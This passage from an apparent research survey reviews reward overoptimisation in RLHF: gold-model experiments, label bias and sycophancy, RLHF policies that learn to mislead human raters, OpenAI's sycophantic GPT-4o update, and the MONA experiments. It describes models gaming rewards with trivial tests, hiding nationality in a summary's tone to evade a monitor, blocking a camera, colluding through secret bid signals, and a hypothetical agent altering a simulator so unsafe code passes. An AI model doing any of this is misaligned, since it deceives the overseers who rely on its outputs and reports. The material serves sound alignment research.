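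The useful KL budget is therefore about log(pM). With an ideal proxy, a larger budget would neither help nor hurt. Such a proxy gives each response its expected gold score given all the comparisons, so maximising the proxy's score cannot lower the expected gold score. A falling gold score means that the proxy estimates gold scores less well than its data allow.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated 300 comparisons for each. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

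The table shows how well four functions of M explain these peak gains for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels.

| Function of M | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The first two are too close to tell apart. With the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, √log M still explained about 95–96% of the variation. An idealised form of KL-penalised optimisation gave much the same results as best-of-N.

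Because of the logarithm, adding data improves a policy slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 60,000 comparisons raises it by 31%, because √(11.0/6.4) is about 1.31. Going from 10,000 to a million adds 22%, and going from a million to 100 million adds 15%. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. A hundredfold increase in comparisons also adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the useful KL budget. These figures are rough because they leave out p and the constant term in the fitted lines.

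The theory does not fully explain why the fit is so good. In the theory, the policy learns nothing about responses outside the comparisons. In the experiment, the proxies scored new responses to new prompts, so the gains depended on generalisation. Each prompt also contributed 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons always meant adding prompts. A hundred times as many comparisons on the same prompts might achieve less.

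### Exploitation in a single step

Best-of-N uses no Bellman backups, yet the gold score still rises and then falls. This confirms that compounding is not necessary for a policy to exploit a learned score.

Zhu and colleagues derive the same rise and fall mathematically for a one-step problem with a short list of responses. To see how it happens, suppose response A has a true score of 1, and responses B and C have true scores of 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 3. The reference policy produces A 49.9% of the time, B 50% and C only 0.1%. The table shows the best policy as the KL penalty weakens.

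| Penalty coefficient | Average learned score | Average true score | How often the policy writes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1% |
| 1/2 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 9% |
| 1/3 | 1.84 | 0.54 | 44% |
| 1/4 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 85% |

At first the policy mainly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. As the penalty weakens, the policy shifts to C, and the true score collapses while the learned score keeps rising. Comparing C with the other two responses often enough would correct C's learned score and prevent the collapse.

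The same remedy helped critics in simulated environments, so the gold-model experiments support the view that critics and reward models share a problem with extrapolation. The gold-model experiments don't show how much backups worsen that problem, because none of them varies the number of backups.

### Errors in the gold model

The gold model's score defines the true reward, so label bias cannot occur. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design.

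The riddle about holes and water shows that a gold model can prefer an answer most people would think is worse. From 30,000 responses, the proxy chose one that described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the pothole counts as an improvement in the experiment, even though most people would prefer the sponge.

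*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a newer gold model, which agreed with human choices in 75.2% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreement is probably random variation among people, which no model could predict. The rest is error in the gold model, and a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would have the same errors.

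A gold model is also easier to imitate than people are. In the 2022 experiments, the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, and it shared its architecture with the proxies. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same strange responses, the gold score stays high and the experiment does not detect the exploitation. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different model families, which should reduce this risk but may not remove it.

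A failure in this setting is therefore more informative than a success. If a remedy cannot prevent overoptimisation when the labels are correct by definition, it will probably also fail with human labels, which add label bias to the same sampling error. A remedy that succeeds may have solved only part of the problem. Suppose the proxy overrates a policy's responses by 2 points relative to the gold model, and the gold model overrates them by 1 point relative to well-informed people. If more comparisons reduce the first error to 0.5 points, the error measured in the experiment falls by 75%, but the total error falls by only half, from 3 points to 1.5.

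The second error could even grow, because Aouad and colleagues' formula allows a larger KL budget when there are more comparisons, and a larger budget lets a policy move further towards whatever the labels overrate. Their advice on setting the budget is therefore safe only if the labels are right. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

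## Studies of human judges and a deployed system

Researchers can study label bias by checking people's judgments against an answer key, a thorough set of software tests or the judgments of experts who have plenty of time. They also need to show that policies learn to exploit the mistakes during optimisation, since otherwise the bias would do little harm.

### How strongly people reward agreement

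A sycophantic model agrees with its users, or flatters them, when it should correct them. One common explanation is that the people who compare responses prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three collections of human comparisons:

- Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, whose crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request.
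- Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers.
- Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

A language model rated how much each response agreed with the user. It also labeled whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. The table compares the preferred response with the alternative.

| Collection | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Difference (points) |
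|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is justified. When the user made a valid factual claim, the preference was about 14 points in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and 4 in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the variation between collections partly reflects who the judges are and the instructions they were given. The collections also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

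Optimisation can amplify even a modest preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, a Bradley-Terry difference of about 0.35 points. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the ideal policy would produce the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses about 35 times as often as the other. This assumes that the reward model learns the whole difference as a reward for agreement, though agreeable responses may also be better in other ways.

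An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tried to allow for those other qualities by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The judges also favoured truthful responses.

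Both studies relied on a language model to describe the responses. The 2026 study's grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples, so its errors could be as large as the 1.5-point difference in Community Alignment. Two other graders gave differences in the same direction.

### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise a well-written falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user who states one and asks for comment. A language model wrote 4,096 responses agreeing with the user, and a reward model picked the most convincing. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between that response and one that corrected the user and explained why, with five judging each pair.

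The workers usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The flattery was not aimed at them, so their mistakes probably came from not knowing the facts.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, had a similar weakness. It scored the agreeing response higher than a brief correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

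Sharma and colleagues then used this reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses from a policy they had instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. The ideal judge's 25% presumably comes from cases where none of the responses corrected the user. The 50-point gap is the reward model's error. Label bias may account for only part of that error, because the reward model may also have failed to reproduce what the workers would have chosen.

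When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the same reward model picked truthful responses more often. This suggests that the model could distinguish truthful responses better than its ordinary scores indicated.

With ordinary policies, optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling against the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three, but two of the three increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

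A confident tone can also mislead judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed responses that sound assertive. The 2023 study had one group of crowdworkers give overall scores and another mark errors, so looking for errors could not influence the scores. But a confident tone may have kept the second group from noticing some errors.

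### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether RLHF can exploit raters' mistakes. They trained small, 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks.

In the reading task, the model saw two possible answers to a question about a long passage and had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

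The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues screened the raters, paid them more for correct judgments and did not tell them which model had produced each answer. Each task used 250 questions.

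For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used PPO to train the policy against one of two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a simple reward rule to imitate the raters. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

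The table shows the changes after training. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Approval (points) | False acceptance | All rating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
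| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't explain these results. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters weren't responsible either.

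The raters' explanations show how training changed the model's answers. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, such as precise economic statistics with named sources. Raters noticed that the untrained version sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

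In the programming task, the training reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the raters themselves. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. The policy therefore learned to score well on a fairly accurate model of how the raters judged.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than under the original rewards. This suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the original rise, since the reinforcement learning was similar.

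### A reward model that never saw the story

The reading results need a serious qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was right. The policy was given only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o rated as too little to settle the answer in about 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

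They then corrected the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed close to 50%. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance. But it did not fall as the learned score rose, so the missing passage may not explain all of the original result.

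Much of the reward models' error in the reading task was therefore model misfit, because no number of human labels would let a reward model check an answer against a passage missing from its input. The raters also made errors, accepting 65–70% of the wrong answers after training even though they had the passage. But the experiment does not show that a reward model given the passage would lead a policy to write wrong answers that raters accept. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it remains unknown how convincing the corrected policy's wrong answers are.

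Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that they had withheld the passage deliberately to imitate people with no time to check a long text. Such supervision occurs in practice, but the team's paper presented the set-up as standard and did not mention the missing passage. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in the earlier work that Wen's team cites had other help in finding the correct answer.

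The programming results are more reliable. Training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The rewards in programming came from real tests, and the policy exploited a weakness that the raters shared.

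Later work supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results do not establish that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

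### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, ChatGPT became more sycophantic after an update to GPT-4o, its default model at the time. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

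The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an exchange Lambert quotes, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

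OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the rollback, including reports that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

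A rating given right after a response can't reflect what the user later thinks of it. This difference is label bias. Because the labels came from real users, imitating their ratings more accurately would not have helped. Human approval rose along with the problem, so even a test with live human judges failed to detect it.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company knew directly, such as which signal it added, which tests passed and who had doubts, because OpenAI had little reason to invent details that make its decision look bad. The account is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI described its assessment as early and wrote that each of several changes "may have played a part". Neither post reports an experiment that removed only the feedback signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused.

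Sycophancy can also arise without any change to the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Sycophancy in a product therefore does not, by itself, prove that human labels were biased.

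### How each error came to light

In every case, someone found the error by comparing ratings with other evidence, which the table lists. The last column is an inference about whether disagreement among reward models would have revealed the error, because these studies did not test ensembles.

| Error | What revealed it | Would reward models have disagreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the reading task | An answer key from readers with no time limit | Probably not, if none of them saw the passage |
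| Faulty programs | The benchmark's full set of tests | No, if all of them copied the same two tests |
| Convincing misconceptions | Known facts | Perhaps where judges were divided, but not where most were wrong |
| Flattery from GPT-4o | Expert testers' doubts, then users' complaints | Probably not, if all of them learned from the same thumbs-up ratings |

The reading task offers some indirect evidence. Its two reward models were trained on data from different people doing different tasks, yet false acceptance rose by about 24 points with both. Neither model had access to the passage, so neither could check an answer against it.

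Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Comparing the two models' scores could reveal errors that came from the particular labels in the first half, but not a bias common to both halves.

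Wen and colleagues also trained a detector to find warning signs in the policy's internal activity. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but on the RLHF policies the detector did little better than chance. It relied on signs of deliberate falsehood, which a policy that has merely learned which arguments succeed may not produce.

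OpenAI could have usefully compared a reward model trained on expert testers' judgments with one trained on users' ratings. The two models might have scored the flattering responses differently.

### Making label bias smaller

Label bias depends on who judges and under what conditions, so better conditions should reduce it. Chandna and colleagues measured the largest gain among these studies, a rise to 72% accuracy, but it came from correcting the models' inputs while the human labels stayed the same.

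Extra time should also help, since the reading task's answer key came from people who had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the raters' expertise, so their results do not show how much a longer limit would help. Their task-specific reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the policy trained against it still misled raters. This is only weak evidence against giving judges more time, because the reward model couldn't use what those judges knew.

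Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgments of more people. This helps if most judges are right about each answer. Suppose raters judge independently and every wrong answer is equally convincing. Before training with the general reward model, each rater would accept a wrong answer 47% of the time, and a majority of five raters would do so 44% of the time. After training, these rates rise to 70% and 84%. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, but a majority vote would still increase the acceptance rate of any wrong answer that more than half the raters would accept.

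Another approach is to give judges AI assistance, such as written critiques or debates between models. Wen and colleagues cite mixed evidence on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues also note that most of this work, except for a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues, has not tested assistance on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that catches ordinary mistakes may miss those that a policy has learned to hide.

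Replacing human judges with AI judges can introduce a new bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading rules, then used the rules to train a 3-billion-parameter model. After 1,000 training steps, rules that emphasised these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played them down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

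Checkable tasks avoid the judges' opinions altogether. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the benefit of this, but also a drawback. In the reading task, only the answer earned a reward, so the explanations did not improve and raters were often left unsure. Checks also catch only the faults they cover. The reward for passing the two simplest tests was perfectly objective, but the policy still learned to pass them with faulty programs.

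Many chatbot requests, such as those for personal advice, have no reference answer to grade against. For these requests, OpenAI's main changes were to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let testers' concerns block a release even when user ratings look good. These changes give more weight to judges who have a clear description of the intended behaviour, but OpenAI did not report in its two posts how much the changes reduced sycophancy.

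## Studies of RLHF over many steps

The judgments described so far each concerned one response to one prompt. Developers also train language models on whole conversations and on long tasks in which the model calls tools, reads the results and acts again. The score may arrive only at the end, so the bandit description no longer fits. Over many steps, a critic that predicts the final score partway through may accumulate errors, as in offline RL. The policy may also learn to take early steps that cause a later judgment to be wrong, even without a critic.

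We can tell these failures apart by comparing the score the critic predicts, the score the policy receives and the true quality of the result. If the critic has accumulated overestimates, its prediction is higher than the score received. If the policy has corrupted the scoring, the score received is higher than the true quality, and the critic may predict that score perfectly.

### Critic errors in a long task

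In PPO, a setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the critic's targets depend on its own later predictions. If the only reward is a final score and there is no discounting, the target is the critic's prediction for the next step at λ = 0, the attempt's final score at λ = 1, and a weighted average of all the later predictions and the final score for values in between.

Let every prediction add an error of ε in the same direction, which is the worst case. The critic's last prediction has only its own error, because its target is the final score. Each step further back adds (1 − λ)ε, so with k steps left the error is

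ε × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − λ)]

The table gives this error as a multiple of ε.

| Steps left | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.95 | 1 |
| 500 | 500 | 25.95 | 1 |

A setting that is harmless in a ten-turn conversation can therefore matter in a 500-step task. Real errors should grow more slowly than this, because they partly cancel out and PPO keeps correcting the critic with new attempts.

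At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline and its errors do not accumulate. GRPO also avoids this accumulation because it compares whole attempts and has no critic. Both approaches are noisy, however, because they credit every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes.

Whether errors compound therefore depends more on the algorithm than on whether the reward came from human comparisons. A developer has the full offline RL problem when training a critic on stored logs of tool use, with targets that include value estimates for tool calls that don't appear in the logs. Sampling fresh attempts and scoring each as a whole avoids compounding, however long the task is.

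### Feedback on whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to teach a simulated student. The model had to discover how the student preferred to learn, such as through discussion or hands-on work, during a conversation of about ten turns. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, compared complete conversations in place of human judges.

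The baseline was single-turn RLHF, in which the judge compared two possible replies at one point in a conversation and estimated their effect on the rest of the conversation. Gemini Ultra preferred the multi-turn RLHF conversations to the baseline's 54.8% of the time when the teacher model had 770 million parameters, and 82% of the time when it had 3 billion.

A method that did better still replaces the reward model, which scores each conversation separately, with a preference model that predicts which of two conversations the judge would choose. The policy learns by competing against a version of itself. At the larger size, Gemini Ultra rated this method's conversations above those from multi-turn RLHF 86% of the time.

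All the multi-turn methods used a critic with the weighted targets described above. The critic made one prediction per turn instead of one per token, which keeps the chain of predictions short. With ten turns of 50 tokens each, predicting at every token would give a chain of 500 steps instead of 10, and at λ = 0.95 the worst-case error would be 26ε instead of 1.45ε. The results show that a bootstrapped critic can work over ten turns, but not how much error it accumulated, because the comparisons varied the feedback and the policy's objective rather than λ.

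Some of the results look more like familiar coverage problems. In another single-turn baseline, Shani and colleagues continued the conversation after each of the two replies and had the judge compare the endings. A smaller judge model preferred the resulting conversations to the ordinary baseline's only 48.5% of the time, even though this method should have made the labels more accurate. They suggest that such estimates become biased as the policy changes, since a reply that worked well with the old policy's follow-up may not work with the new one's.

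In another experiment, a model sold cars and the reward was the sale price, so the true objective was known. Training directly on the price gave an average of 58.4, while multi-turn RLHF with a reward model learned from comparisons reached 53.2, about 9% less. Training with a preference model, also learned from comparisons, reached 58.6, about the same as training on the price.

The experiments used small models talking to simulated partners. In the teaching task, Gemini Ultra both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment could not detect bias in those labels.

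### Early steps that spoil a later judgment

Shani and colleagues argue for judging whole conversations because the value of an early step often becomes clear only later. For example, when a chatbot asks a clarifying question instead of answering, a rater cannot tell whether that was wise until the user replies. But training that rewards early steps for later scores also rewards early steps that raise the later score by making it less accurate.

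Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and tested a way to prevent it. Ordinary RL adjusts each step to increase the sum of all the rewards that follow. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) adjusts each step to increase only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

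In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was mainly the share of these tests it passed.

After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had taught the model to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on those tests.

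The grade for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose varied and trivial tests both get full marks, and the program passes 70% of the varied tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary RL then credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for varied tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases, so the model has no reason to make the tests easier.

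In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

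A model trained with ordinary RL exceeded this limit while almost never triggering a monitor that penalised references to nationality. The model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, the model's reward fell sharply. With MONA, the reward stayed near 0.4 and the swap made almost no difference.

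The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide references to nationality. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded these references, and the model still hid them. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Both tasks have only two steps, too few for much error to accumulate in a critic. The third task removes critic error entirely. An agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, can push two boxes into a hole. It earns one point for each box and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both.

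The experimenters computed the agent's behaviour with exact Bellman backups on a table of every state, so no fitting error could compound. Blocking the camera earned an extra point, which would have been worthwhile even if it took 99 extra moves, and an episode lasted at most 50. An agent that looked far enough ahead therefore blocked the camera, while one that looked only a single step ahead, with good approval, did not. The longer horizon caused reward hacking by letting the agent find a plan that earned more reward, even though every value was correct for the reward as written.

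Ordinary RL does not always find such plans. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including secret signals in their bids, but never settled on one. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to problems with the training set-up, so the result is only weak evidence that collusion is hard to learn.

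### The cost of optimising one step at a time

MONA nearly always earns less measured reward than ordinary RL because it does not optimise total reward. Its true performance may also be worse, depending on the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn. If approval instead equals the future reward a human expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation.

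Few overseers can forecast that well. In the grid world, approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which is a generous assumption. When the experimenters added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to solve the task reliably. A range of horizons was still long enough for this but too short for the agent to discover the camera trick. This range extended to longer horizons when blocking the camera took more boxes. In a real task, nobody would know the range's upper limit in advance.

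MONA's disadvantage is greatest when a good plan looks bad to people. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts at first took for a mistake. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

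Letting the overseer judge steps by their outcomes removes much of the protection. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision using the policy's summary, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision scored. The policy soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. Shani and colleagues' second baseline also used outcome-based feedback, continuing each conversation to its end before comparing the replies. Seeing the outcome helps an overseer recognise when a seemingly bad step was good, but it also rewards the policy for disguising bad outcomes.

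MONA does not address mistakes within a single step. A model can still flatter a user or write a program that lists the expected test answers, and the approval may carry label bias. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

### A general argument about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger extends beyond a few badly designed tasks. In one example, a coding agent runs a power grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

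They assume that a designer fixes a learned reward for outcomes in advance, and that an agent with full knowledge of its environment chooses the policy that maximises that reward. An outcome can be everything that happens over a long task. Errors cannot compound, because the agent chooses its whole policy at once and there is no critic.

A result counts as catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best a policy can do without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot run by an untrained network would fall over and do little harm. The lower baseline comes from skilfully maximising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this baseline to be far lower, because a very capable agent could rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal.

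To keep the average true value at or above a threshold v, the learned reward must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here q is slightly above the lower baseline, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taking the easiest outcome and averaging over possible environments. The factor 1/p appears because describing one safe outcome is not enough. That outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the designer has to provide roughly 1/p alternatives.

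If v is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. A judge's choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons if p is one in a billion, but about 23,000 might be enough if p is one in 10,000. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the number of alternatives could be in the millions or billions, but this is a rough judgment.

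The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes and redefines p as the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is doubtful for broad groups. If all outcomes where the power stays on without touching the safety limits formed one group, some policy could almost always reach it, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only about two bits.

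Another option is to keep updating the reward while the agent acts, which the theorems do not cover. They also do not cover approval for individual steps, as in MONA, because they concern rewards that depend only on outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting optimisation can help. Even when learned rewards may contain very little information about the true reward, at least one of them, combined with a strong enough KL penalty, does better than the higher baseline, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good. This fits the rise and fall of true quality in the gold-model experiments. The theorem guarantees that a suitable penalty exists but gives no method for finding it.

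## Trials of offline RL remedies in RLHF

Finding the right strength for a KL penalty is hard, and KL divergence may be the wrong quantity to penalise. Offline RL offers several other ways to stop a policy from exploiting a learned score, and various teams have tried them on language models since 2023.

### When a KL penalty costs almost nothing

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can earn a very high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays near zero, if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed. Scores are heavy-tailed when the probability of scoring above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, if U is the score of a response from the reference policy, then e^(at) · P(U > t) grows without limit for every a > 0.

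The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high score t, and make all the responses that score above t more likely, in equal proportion, until together they have probability c/t. They add at least about c to the average score, because each of them scores more than t. If p is their new probability and q was their old one, the KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table gives this divergence for c = 10 and three kinds of tail.

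| Chance that the reference policy scores above t | New policy scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses | New policy scores above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal distribution (light-tailed) | 5,000 | 5 million |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain at least 10 points at a smaller and smaller KL penalty by relying on rarer and more extreme responses. No KL coefficient prevents this, since the score can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks. If the extreme scores are reward-model errors and true quality is light-tailed, the policy ends up no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

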